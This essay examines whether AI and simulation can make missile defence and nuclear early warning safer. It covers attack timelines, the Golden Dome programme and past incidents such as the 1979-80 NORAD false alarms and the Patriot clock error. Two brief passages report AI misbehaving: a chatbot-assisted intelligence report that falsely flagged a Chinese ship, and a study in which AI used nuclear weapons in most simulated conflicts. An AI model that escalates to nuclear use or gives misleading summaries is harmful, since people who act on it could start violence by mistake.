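# Can better AI and simulation make strategic defence safer? The case for refinement and the objections from fallibility

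## What strategic defence does and how it can go wrong

Strategic defence means the sensors, computers, interceptors and people that warn of a long-range missile attack on a country and try to stop it. Early warning detects launches and tells leaders whether an attack is under way. Battle management is the software and staff that track threats, assign interceptors to them and judge the result. The United States has spent about $400 billion in 2020 dollars on ballistic missile defence over more than 65 years, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025).

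Advocates argue that these systems grow safer with time because engineers learn from each incident and can use AI and rigorous simulation to remove faults before they kill anyone. This is the refinement argument. Critics raise fallibility objections: sensors will conflict, adversaries will surprise the defender, software and people will err, and no test short of a real attack can show how much danger is left. To judge between these positions, it helps to know what the systems must do in the half hour they have.

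### From launch to impact

Suppose Russia fires a missile at the United States. Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, reconstructed what follows minute by minute. About one minute after launch, an American infrared satellite detects the rocket's hot plume. The data go immediately to several warning teams, including those at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attack, and at US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. General Paul Selva explained in *Air & Space Forces Magazine* that the heat signature identifies the type of rocket and that the satellite also locates the launch point. By minute four, the teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that the threat is real.

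If the answer is medium or high, staff notify the president and connect whatever advisers they can reach to a conference call between minutes four and nine. By minute ten, the head of Strategic Command has briefed the president on the threat and the options for responding, including the civilian deaths each would cause. Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight only between minutes ten and fifteen, when the teams confirm the attack and computers update the predicted points of impact. The first briefing on retaliation therefore rests on one kind of sensor, and data from the second kind arrive while the president is already deliberating.

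In Blair's timetable, the president has until about minute 17 to decide. The Pentagon's war room then checks the president's identity against a code and, by minute 20, sends an order about half the length of a tweet. Crews authenticate it, and the land-based missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27. The Russian warheads begin to explode between minutes 27 and 30. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, worked through the same half hour and gave the president less time to weigh the options, two to three minutes at best. Both are outside reconstructions of a secret procedure, so the exact minutes are somewhat uncertain, but neither leaves much time to recheck the evidence.

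For decades the United States built its interceptors to stop a few missiles from a state such as North Korea. A missile launched from there would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston. The American Physical Society divides such a flight into three phases. During the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, the engines burn. During the midcourse phase, which lasts 20 to 30 minutes, the warhead coasts through space along with whatever else the missile has released. The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere and lasts less than a minute. Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the only system now deployed to defend the continental United States against these missiles, launches interceptors from Alaska and California that try to ram the warhead while it coasts.

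Commanders can fire interceptors without waiting for a presidential decision because they hold the authority in advance, as the analyst Thomas Karako explained in Fox News' *What would happen if North Korea fires a missile at the US*. Advance authority is easier to accept for interceptors than it would be for nuclear weapons. Both decisions rely on the same warning data, but a mistaken interceptor launch wastes money and leaves one fewer interceptor for the next missile, while a mistaken nuclear strike would hit a country that had not attacked.

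### Kinds of error

A false alarm is a report of an attack when there is none. *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, a short survey from the Bavarian research institute bidt, includes the example of a Soviet satellite that reported five incoming missiles in September 1983. A missed attack is a real attack that is reported too late or not at all. Blair thought that stealthy cruise missiles fired from stealthy submarines off the American coast would probably escape detection for their whole flight.

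Operators who demand more evidence before reporting an attack will raise fewer false alarms but miss more attacks. To reduce both errors at once, they need better evidence, which is a large part of what advocates hope AI will supply.

Misidentification means mistaking a friendly, civilian or harmless object for a hostile one, or the reverse. On 28 January 2024, an attack drone reached Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, as a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired an interceptor, and the attack drone killed three soldiers and wounded more than 40. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, classify this as a failure of discrimination after detection.

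A defender can also fire at a warhead and fail to stop it. Much of the difficulty is physical. A cheap, light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead in space because there is no air to slow it, and Wright (2026) judges in *Space-based Missile Defense* that decades of work have not solved this problem. An interceptor that strikes during the boost phase avoids the decoys, but American and Russian solid-fuel missiles burn out in about three minutes, and North Korea's Hwasong-18 appears to take less. The missile's plume is easy to spot from orbit but shows only roughly where the body of the missile is. Even a collision may only shorten the flight, and the warhead can still explode wherever it comes down. The American Physical Society's study group concluded that no missile defence built so far has proved effective against realistic threats from intercontinental missiles.

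How much a false alarm matters depends on what leaders can do before it clears up. After about half an hour, nothing lands and the warning is shown to be false. A country that intends to wait that long can survive a false alarm, though its leaders might still do something rash in the meantime. Launch on warning is a policy or option of firing nuclear weapons after warning of an attack but before the attack lands. Leaders would have to decide at around minute 17, before proof that the alarm was false could arrive at around minute 30. The United States calls its version "launch under attack", and Lewis points out that nobody can cancel the order afterwards.

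The hurry comes mostly from the land-based missiles, which sit in fixed silos that an attacker can target. In Blair's timetable, the submarines begin firing at minutes 35 to 40, after Russian warheads have exploded on American soil, and the bombers release their weapons eight to twelve hours after the first launch. A country that relied on its submarines could treat a warning as a reason to get ready and wait. It would still have false alarms, but far less would depend on each one.

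### Reliability and safety

A system is reliable if it does what its builders built it to do, and safe if it does not cause disaster. People often assume that a reliable system is therefore safe, and for many machines this is roughly true. A reliable brake, for example, makes a car safer.

The American launch-order system is reliable by design but unsafe in at least one respect. It carries a president's order to the crews within minutes, and its designers required no second person to approve the order and provided no way to recall it. Both choices make the system more reliable, since an enemy could block any extra step or a fault could interrupt it. But if the order rests on a false alarm, the system delivers it just as quickly. Every component works, every crew follows its training, and the result is a nuclear war that nobody had reason to start. Blair knew personally of a case in which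 Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted an exercise launch order as a real one. The mistake was human, but a network built to relay orders quickly will also relay a mistaken order if it carries the right codes.

Some safety features would reduce reliability. A recall code, for example, would let a president undo a mistake, but an enemy could steal or forge it. The difference between safety and reliability matters for the refinement argument because most tests of defence equipment measure whether it did its job. A run of successes is evidence about reliability, but it is evidence about safety only if doing the job perfectly would be safe in the circumstances that actually arise.

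### What AI means here

The word covers several kinds of program, and they fail in different ways.

Learned classifiers sort warheads from decoys using measurements such as brightness and size. The program derives its sorting rule from labelled examples, instead of being given one by a programmer, and applies it to new objects. As bidt notes, whether an object counts as bright or large is a matter of degree, and the data in an alarm are usually incomplete, so even a good classifier will sometimes be wrong.

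Other software combines sensor data, first working out which blips from different sensors belong to the same object. Data from satellites and radars can then be used to calculate the missile's type, launch angle, speed, size and landing point, according to Gulf Times' *How the US tracks ballistic missile launches*. Some launch notices can go out automatically, for short-range weapons that threaten neither the United States nor its allies, while the serious ones go to human analysts.

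A third use is to recommend which weapon to fire. In a large attack, each of hundreds of missiles might be within reach of several interceptors. The defence must assign interceptors to missiles within seconds, leave some missiles for later layers, and ignore apparent launches that are really debris. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the American programme, think such an attack would leave no time for a human to decide on each shot.

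Language models, the technology behind chatbots, summarise reports and draft documents for staff. They are less directly involved in the use of weapons than the other three, but a bad summary can still lead to military action. According to the Pentagon's account in The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, an AI-assisted intelligence report in spring 2026 falsely flagged a Chinese ship as carrying components related to nuclear weapons and nearly led to an American boarding operation. An analyst had apparently used a chatbot to help produce the report. This misidentification did not require a radar or satellite to malfunction.

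### Golden Dome in late 2026

Golden Dome, initially called Iron Dome for America, is the American homeland missile defence programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), earlier administrations tried to stop missiles from rogue states and accidental launches, and relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation to deter Russia and China. Trump's order broadened the aim to defence against any foreign aerial attack on the homeland.

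Guetlein (2026), a Space Force general, told senators in *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America* that the necessary technology exists today and that the hard part is bringing it together across many organisations. Much of it does exist: early-warning radars, infrared satellites, the interceptors in Alaska and California, and the Aegis, THAAD and Patriot systems. The programme is adding more tracking satellites and a command-and-control network so that any sensor can pass its data to the best-placed interceptor.

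Interceptors in orbit are the most disputed component. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests by August 2026, and flight tests begin in 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Guetlein has told Congress that the interceptors might not be part of the final design, as Federal News Network reported in *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026).

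In September Guetlein described two stages. The first, due in 2028, is meant to protect against a rogue state or a "decapitation" strike, meaning a surprise attack on the country's leaders. The second, due in 2035, is the full system. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the 2028 version may be mostly the existing Alaska system with some additions. That would be much less than the president's order described.

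The cost figures are hard to compare because they cover different things. Guetlein puts the programme at $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) gives about $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that could broadly do what the order asked. In Defense One's *Golden Dome defenders push back on $1.2T cost estimate*, Guetlein replied that the office "did not estimate the architecture that we're building". He may well be right, but the Pentagon keeps most of that architecture secret, and the budget office says the Pentagon has refused to brief its analysts.

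Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that the budget office's own design includes 7,800 interceptor satellites, enough to engage up to ten intercontinental missiles launched at nearly the same time, or 780 satellites per missile. So many are needed because, as Wright explains, satellites in low orbit keep moving, and only a few are close enough to any one launch site at a given moment. The office still expected a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack to overwhelm the whole system.

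The newest reports on Golden Dome are mostly about money. According to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026), Senate appropriators proposed in mid-November to add $9.4 billion for fiscal 2027 to a base of about $400 million. The Pentagon had asked for about $17.5 billion in total. The appropriators also called for an independent cost estimate. The White House asked Congress to allow $5 billion more under a stopgap budget, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed*. Marcia Holmes, the deputy director, said that the command-and-control system had "passed with flying colors" in its tests. Her remark is weak evidence of either reliability or safety, because her office has released few specifics and outsiders cannot tell how hard the tests were.

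The programme's leaders want AI and automation mainly for speed. Guetlein said in September that command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with people making the decisions, and can become more automated as the threat accelerates. Major General Mark Piper of NORAD has argued for an automated network that detects threats and responds in milliseconds, as La Nación reported in *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. A programme spokesperson also named AI as a way to cut costs. Guetlein came closest to a safety claim in his testimony, where he said that the shield will "expand decision space", which presumably means giving the president more time and more options. Faster machines could do that, but they could also commit the country to a course of action before the president has understood the situation. Which happens depends on what the machines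 are allowed to do without human approval.

### The question in two forms

Refinement could lower the risk of a catastrophic error without lowering it enough. Suppose, to use invented figures, that better sensors and software cut the chance of such an error from 1 per cent a year to 0.1 per cent. If the years are independent and nothing else changes, the chance of at least one error in 50 years falls from about 40 per cent to about 5 per cent. Someone could be impressed by that improvement and still think 5 per cent far too high when the error might be a nuclear war. To persuade that person, an advocate of refinement has to justify accepting a 5 per cent risk and explain how anyone measured it.

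## The argument that refinement makes strategic defence safer

Generals, campaigners for missile defence and academics who study nuclear risk all make parts of the refinement argument. Most of them defend one or two parts and take the rest for granted. The whole argument has five premises:

1. Incidents reveal causes.
2. Engineers can remove a known cause without adding new ones that are just as bad.
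3. Simulation exposes faults that no incident has yet shown.
4. AI makes fewer errors than the people and older programs it assists, and it gives leaders more time to decide.
5. What matters is whether the new system is safer than the old one, not whether it is perfect.

Parts of this argument are older than modern AI. In 1985, two years after President Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet missiles, the computer scientist John McCarthy defended missile defence software. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* argues that cheaper launches and better sensors, computing and AI have since made such a shield far more feasible. That argument is about whether a shield would stop missiles. The claim that AI could make an accidental war less likely comes mainly from academics, and it is a minority view. For *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025)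 used a chatbot to search for works since 2022 on AI and nuclear weapons and got several hundred hits. Lin excluded some, including those that gave the US military's own views, and found the prevailing sentiment in the rest negative.

### Learning from failure

The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 illustrates what advocates mean by learning from an incident. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, describe what the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, faced. A siren sounded, a red screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike", and the computer gave the report its highest level of confidence. Petrov put the odds of a real attack at about 50/50 and reported a malfunction. The satellite had measured only a flash, but the display presented the interpretation of that flash as if it were an observation. Engineers could learn this without anyone having died. Incidents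 that investigators could not explain, or explained wrongly, would count against this first premise.

The same paper suggests a repair, which is to show the operator the word "flash" and leave the interpretation to a person. Horowitz and his co-authors acknowledge that the operator must then take an extra step. This matters because the American warning teams in Blair's timetable have about three minutes to report. An advocate can admit this and still defend the second premise, which requires only that each repair remove more danger than it adds.

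In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that militaries want their systems to work and test them strictly. Horowitz, a Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024, adds that a system with large safety flaws does not, by definition, work well. That last claim seems doubtful, because the American launch-order system works well without being safe. Militaries certainly have a motive to remove faults that stop a weapon from working, but their motive to remove faults that only make it unsafe may be weaker. Repairs that caused later accidents, or old failures that returned after engineers thought they had fixed them, would count against the second premise.

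Waiting for incidents is a slow and dangerous way to learn, so advocates also want to find faults in advance. In 2007 a software fault made eight American F-22 fighters lose navigation, fuel systems and some communications as they crossed the international date line. A simulated crossing would presumably have exposed the fault using only some computer time. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the vice director of Golden Dome, described this aim after the programme's first large tests: "We want to learn where failure is so we can build to success" (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026).

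AI could itself look for weaknesses in a country's own nuclear command system. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) lists this among the benefits described in *The Unavoidable Technology* (Cox and Williams, 2021). Work of roughly this kind is under way. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is still bringing AI into the cybersecurity of its nuclear command systems, although AI in nuclear operations generally has a lower priority than AI in planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

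Early warning depends on simulation more than most fields do. Horowitz points out that any learned classifier for the task would have to train on simulated attacks, because there is no large collection of data from real nuclear attacks. Engineers would probably test it on simulated attacks too. If the simulated missiles were wrong in some respect, the classifier could learn the mistake and then pass a test that contained the same mistake. A fault that appeared in real use but not in an earlier simulation of the same situation would count against the third premise.

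### Aviation as the model

Commercial aviation is the obvious model for this kind of learning. Horowitz and colleagues cite airliners and nuclear power plants as places where automation has improved safety and reliability. In aviation, investigators find out why an aircraft crashed, the manufacturer changes a part or the airlines change their training, and the same crash becomes less likely on every aircraft of that type. Several conditions make this possible:

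- **Many flights.** Airlines make millions of flights a year. Rare faults therefore show up, and it soon becomes clear whether a repair has worked.
- **Open investigation.** Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009 and killed everyone on board. French investigators published a full report, with an English translation, that any airline or rival manufacturer could study.
- **No enemy.** Nobody designs a storm to defeat the autopilot. Terrorists do attack aircraft, but most of the causes that investigators look for are not trying to stay hidden.
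- **A safe way to stop.** An airline that is unsure about an aircraft can leave it on the ground. A country cannot switch off its early warning for several months while engineers look for a fault.

Aviation also has cases that count against the advocates' argument. Boeing gave its 737 MAX an automated flight-control feature, meant to improve how the aircraft handled, that caused fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. Schwartz and Horowitz mention it among the pessimists' examples. An advocate can fairly reply that investigators found the cause and regulators grounded the aircraft until Boeing had changed it. But that reply depends on the conditions above, and regulators grounded the aircraft only after the second crash.

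Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green do not take the comparison with airlines very far. They note that airlines can put safety first, whereas militaries must balance it against effectiveness against an opponent. Nuclear forces must always be ready to launch immediately but must never launch by accident, and the political scientist Scott Sagan, whom they cite, considers it effectively impossible to meet both demands. Horowitz and his colleagues add that older automation, which follows rules written by experts, does well in predictable settings and often badly in new ones. Most flights are predictable, but a nuclear attack would be unlike anything the rule-writers had seen.

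### Fewer errors and more time

AI's supporters care most about the fourth premise. Schwartz and Horowitz, whose study is about whether automation makes nuclear threats more believable, summarise the optimists' case that AI could reduce false alarms and missed attacks at the same time, because it can process far more data than people can under severe time pressure. Tamburrini (2023) reports in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI* that the US National Security Commission on AI took a similar view and recommended AI for early warning, launch detection and combining data from several sensors. Horowitz adds that the people AI would assist are sometimes tired, angry or badly trained, and that their mistakes already kill people.

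"Fewer errors" can mean different things to different governments. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues reported that American officials worried most about false alarms, while Chinese officials worried more about missing a surprise attack and were investing in AI partly for that reason. A program could cut missed attacks sharply, raise false alarms slightly and still make fewer errors in total, but that might not make the world safer. To show that AI makes accidental war less likely, an advocate has to show that false alarms fall, or at least don't rise.

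The claim about time is easier to quantify. Horowitz thinks that faster recognition of a launch could "buy back time" for leaders to think. Even an instant assessment would save only the three minutes or so that the warning teams now take. In Blair's timetable, the president has roughly seven minutes between the end of the briefing and the deadline, which would become ten if all the saved time went to the president. On Lewis's tighter estimate of two to three minutes, the time to deliberate would at least double. The saving is modest, but a president in that position would surely want it.

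It is less certain that the president would get more time to decide. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) says only that AI could greatly reduce the risk of unintended escalation if it can extend the time for decisions. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warns that states may instead rush to automate and respond sooner, which would shorten that time. It would count against the fourth premise if AI made more mistakes in trials than unaided crews or older programs, or if leaders in exercises gained no extra time to think.

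Horowitz also describes the opposite error, a "trust gap", in which users trust a technology less than they should because it has improved faster than its reputation. Union generals in the American Civil War kept muzzle-loading rifles when better breech-loading ones were available, which probably hurt their army's performance. A warning centre that ignored a good AI system might likewise fail to recognise a false alarm that the system had correctly identified. This is a reasonable argument against assuming that refusing AI is the cautious choice. But Horowitz concedes that a little distrust could be a useful hedge in missile warning, and that it is too early to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI affects nuclear stability.

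### An adviser that argues for a false alarm

Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, suggests that AI might only slightly speed up warning of an attack, because American satellites already detect launches within seconds and computers already sort the data. Sankaran is more interested in the fear of starting a nuclear war by mistake, and proposes a program that would generate arguments during a crisis that the alarm is false.

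Engineers would first train the program on past false alarms and early-warning failures. When a new alert arrived, the program would compare it with these cases, check evidence beyond the sensor data, and list for leaders the reasons to doubt that the attack was real. Petrov did something similar. He doubted the alert partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, which is a judgement about strategy rather than about whether a satellite is working.

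Sankaran's other example is Leonard Perroots, an American general who advised against raising readiness during a NATO exercise in 1983, when parts of the Soviet forces had moved to an unusual level of alert. A presidential advisory board later called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Perroots had acted on instinct, but an adviser of the kind Sankaran wants could have given him reasons that his superiors could have checked.

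A program that produces arguments for restraint is more attractive than one that only reports a probability of attack, because a person can examine an argument without trusting the program that produced it. However, the training data would contain many false alarms and no real nuclear missile attack, so the program could learn what false alarms have in common but not what distinguishes them from a real attack. It would also produce arguments for restraint during a real attack. A country that can wait and retaliate from its submarines could accept that risk fairly easily, but a country that fears losing its whole arsenal in the first strike probably would not.

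### Better than the old system

The more careful advocates acknowledge that no early-warning system will be perfect. Sankaran quotes Fred Iklé, an American defence official under Reagan, who said that anyone promising a totally safe and reliable launch-on-warning posture was a fool. Sankaran accepts this and asks how close AI could bring us to such a posture. People who reject AI because it will sometimes fail are comparing it with a flawless system, when the actual alternative is the present one, with software faults and exhausted officers.

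Peters (2026), of the Heritage Foundation, gives the bluntest recent version of this argument in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*. He wants military planners to use AI to predict how an adversary would react to an American strike. In his invented example, the United States destroys a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons, and the program estimates a 68 per cent chance of a large conventional reply, 20 per cent of no reply, and 12 per cent of a nuclear strike on Guam or Hawaii. Peters argues that "it's irresponsible not to use" AI tools if they can predict such reactions better than people can.

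The conditional is sound, but it is hard to see how anyone could show that its condition is met. Peters himself describes these situations as largely unprecedented. A weather forecaster who gives a 12 per cent chance of rain can compare a thousand such forecasts with what happened, but there is no similar record of American strikes on Chinese bases. Nobody has scored human judgements of these situations either, so the comparison with human judgement has the same problem.

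Not every supporter accepts the modest standard. Edwards (2026) reports in *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, promised an "impenetrable shield" in April. Advocates who ask critics to stop demanding perfection should probably object to such promises too.

The fifth premise is about what standard to use, so no equipment test could refute it directly. Evidence that leaders take greater risks when they have a better system would count against it, because comparing the old and new machines would then leave out part of the danger.

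### Three conclusions

People who accept the argument often conclude that the new system is safer than the old one, that it is safe enough to rely on, and that it is safe enough to act without human approval. Each of these conclusions requires stronger support than the one before.

To show that a system has become **safer than before**, an advocate needs the second premise and at least one of the first, third and fourth. The improvement can come from studying incidents, from simulation or from better AI, but the changes must not introduce dangers as great as those they remove. AI brings some new dangers, such as an enemy planting false data to mislead the program. The fifth premise is needed only to turn this conclusion into the advice that a country which is going to run some system anyway should run the new one.

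The five premises are all about improvement, but whether a defence is safe enough to rely on depends on how much danger remains. All five could be true while the remaining risk was still too high, so an advocate also needs an estimate of that risk and a reason to accept it. The estimate would have to come largely from simulation, because there are no data from real attacks. The argument therefore needs a stronger third premise, that simulation can show how many faults remain as well as find them. Justifying the remaining risk is also difficult, according to Horowitz and colleagues, because the scale of a nuclear war makes it hard to say how safe is safe enough.

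A system that acts without human approval must be safe enough with nobody checking it. The relevant comparison is therefore between AI alone and AI with a person reviewing its reports, whereas the fourth premise compares AI with the people it assists. Suppose, with invented figures, that a crew working alone wrongly reports an attack in 1 of every 100 ambiguous events, and a program does so in 1 of every 1,000. If the crew reviews the program's reports and rejects four out of five false ones, together they wrongly report an attack in 1 of every 5,000 events. Removing the crew would then make a false report five times as likely, even though the program alone makes a tenth as many as the crew alone.

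Human review also has drawbacks. The crew takes time, and it will sometimes reject a report of a real attack. These drawbacks can justify letting interceptors fire automatically, since a delay may lose the chance to intercept and a mistaken launch wastes a missile. Major General Piper's network, which responds in milliseconds, would leave no time for a person to approve each shot. The drawbacks are a much weaker reason to automate a nuclear launch, and most of the optimists refuse to go that far. In a passage that Schwartz and Horowitz quote, Cox and Williams write, "We cannot outsource nuclear decision-making." Peters agrees, and mentions a King's College London study in which AI used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated conflicts.

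Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin are the exception among the writers Schwartz and Horowitz discuss. In 2019 they argued that the United States might need an automated, AI-based system to respond to a nuclear attack, because hypersonic and stealthy weapons could cripple the American command system before anyone ordered retaliation. This is an argument for reliability, since they wanted to make sure that retaliation would happen.

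## What incidents have taught, and which failures came back

The refinement argument claims that incidents reveal causes, and that engineers can remove a known cause without adding new ones that are just as bad. Both claims apply to the past as well as the future, so six incidents between 1979 and 2026 can help test them. The first two were false alarms in American early warning. The other four happened in wartime, to forces defending against aircraft and short-range missiles. Those forces fire far more often than forces guarding against nuclear attack, so they have more chances to learn. Most of them were using Patriot or Aegis, which are also parts of Golden Dome.

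Engineers can permanently fix a particular fault, such as a bad chip, but a different fault can still cause the same kind of failure later. It therefore helps to ask both whether the original fault was fixed and whether that kind of failure has happened again.

### Two false alarms at NORAD

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers reported a mass missile attack on the United States. Someone had accidentally fed test data into the live warning system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. NORAD was testing its software on the same computers that processed real warnings.

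NORAD addressed the cause by setting up an equivalent set of computers at a separate site, at a cost of $16 million, and moving its software testing there. GAO concluded that this type of false alarm should not happen again.

A different type of failure occurred seven months later. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's command post received a different warning. According to Hart and Goldwater (1980), *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, officers recognised the alarm as false within minutes because the satellites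 and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different attacks.

The two senators also report that a faulty chip caused the false warning. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a filler message to check that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip was randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. On 6 June, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The fault reappeared, Strategic Air Command received another false warning, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Only afterwards did NORAD switch to its backup computer. The November alarm had already shown the danger of running tests on a system connected to the command posts, but the lesson drawn from it seems to have been specifically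 about test data.

Several laboratories examined the chip for tarnish, and all ruled it out. Engineers had identified the component that failed but apparently not why it failed. The repairs did not depend on knowing the cause. NORAD changed the filler message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning and added software to check that each outgoing message matched the data that had gone in. It also gave its staff a display of what they were sending, which they previously could not see. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's report with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews.

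The new message format is probably the best evidence in the record for the advocates of refinement. It stopped similar chip failures from turning a routine line check into a report of an attack, while replacing the chip would have fixed only one machine.

GAO did not think every false alarm could be prevented this way. In October 1979, a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a missile launch. In March 1980, one of four missiles the Soviet Union fired in a training exercise appeared at first to be heading for the United States. GAO thought false launch reports could recur because nobody can build a system that covers every exception.

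NORAD repaired the faults behind the 1979 and 1980 alarms within about a year, but replacing the ageing system around them took much longer. Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) that NORAD had addressed those faults, but that "false events have not stopped". NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts also did not process data identically, so they could reach different assessments of the same event. The Air Force had known this since 1980 and had removed about half of the differences. The Pentagon had promised replacement computers by 1987, but the date had slipped to 1992 at the earliest. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) records that after almost eight years, no phase of the five modernisation programmes was working.

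People also went on confusing exercises with real attacks, though in a different organisation. In January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency ran an unannounced missile drill. An employee took it for a real attack and sent a warning to phones across the state, a mistake that a separate test site in Colorado could not have prevented. The Federal Communications Commission found that the drill's recorded message had included the words "this is not a drill". The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction.

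### The Patriot's clock

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery assigned to protect the air base there did not fire at the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) attributes the failure to how the battery's computer calculated time.

After a Patriot radar detects a possible Scud, the software predicts where the missile should appear next and processes signals only from a small region there, called the range gate. If it detects an object in that region, it classifies the object as a Scud. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time since the last detection, so an error in the software's time puts the range gate in the wrong place.

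The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. Binary notation cannot express 0.1 exactly, just as decimal notation cannot express one third exactly. As the computer scientist Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out, the computer had room for only enough digits to store 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is very slightly too small. The error then builds up as follows:

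- Error per tick of the clock: 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.0000000954 seconds.
- Ticks in 100 hours: 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000.
- Total error after 100 hours: 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954, or about 0.343 seconds.

GAO calculates that this moved the range gate by 687 metres, which implies a Scud travelling at about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere, the same report gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second, which would make the shift about 575 metres. Both figures are far above the roughly 137 metres at which the Patriot would lose its target, a shift that took around 20 hours.

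Skeel noticed that the inaccurate clock could not explain this by itself. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If the software gets both times wrong by the same proportion, it gets the difference between them wrong by only about one part in a million, which is harmless. But programmers had since modified the software to cope with fast ballistic missiles, and had added a more accurate way of converting the time. It was needed in about half a dozen places, and they did not insert it in all of them. The computer therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, and the result was wrong by the whole third of a second.

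This is a strong counterexample to the claim that repairs remove more danger than they add, because the old error had been cancelling itself out until a partial correction stopped that.

The Army had learned about the problem two weeks before the attack. American commanders had declined to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them, and on 11 February the Patriot's project office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to time, so it would reach 50 per cent, where tracking fails, after about 20 hours. Army officials did not do this calculation because they assumed that nobody ran a Patriot for that long.

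The Army released corrected Patriot software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could cause a problem, but did not say how long was too long. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, one day after the soldiers died, because the Army needed time to arrange transport in a war zone.

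The Army found the fault and corrected it within days, but 28 people died because neither the correction nor a usable warning reached the battery in time. Afterwards the Army ran an endurance test to look for other faults that appear only after long use, and GAO independently checked the corrected calculation. There is no sign that this clock error has returned. The F-22's fault at the date line was loosely similar, because its software also worked until the aircraft did something the programmers had not allowed for.

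### Friendly jets taken for threats

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The battery's display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically with a code, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, followed their rules and fired.

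The board found many contributing causes. The Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use around the world, instead of the threat from Iraq, and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land could meet them. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the query, had a fault, probably a loss of power that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second kind of query. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see which other aircraft were flying in the wider area. The planners who wrote the procedure for returning aircraft had not taken the Patriots' positions into account. Even a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

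US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, gave a narrower explanation. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the command's investigators blamed the failed transponder, judged that the crew had followed the existing rules and found no negligence. The two accounts are compatible, but they suggest different repairs. Someone who read only the American one might fix the transponder and leave the classification criteria unchanged. The British recommended closer coordination between the people who plan airspace and the people who use it. They also wanted every aircraft's transponder checked after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every way a Tornado's transponder could fail.

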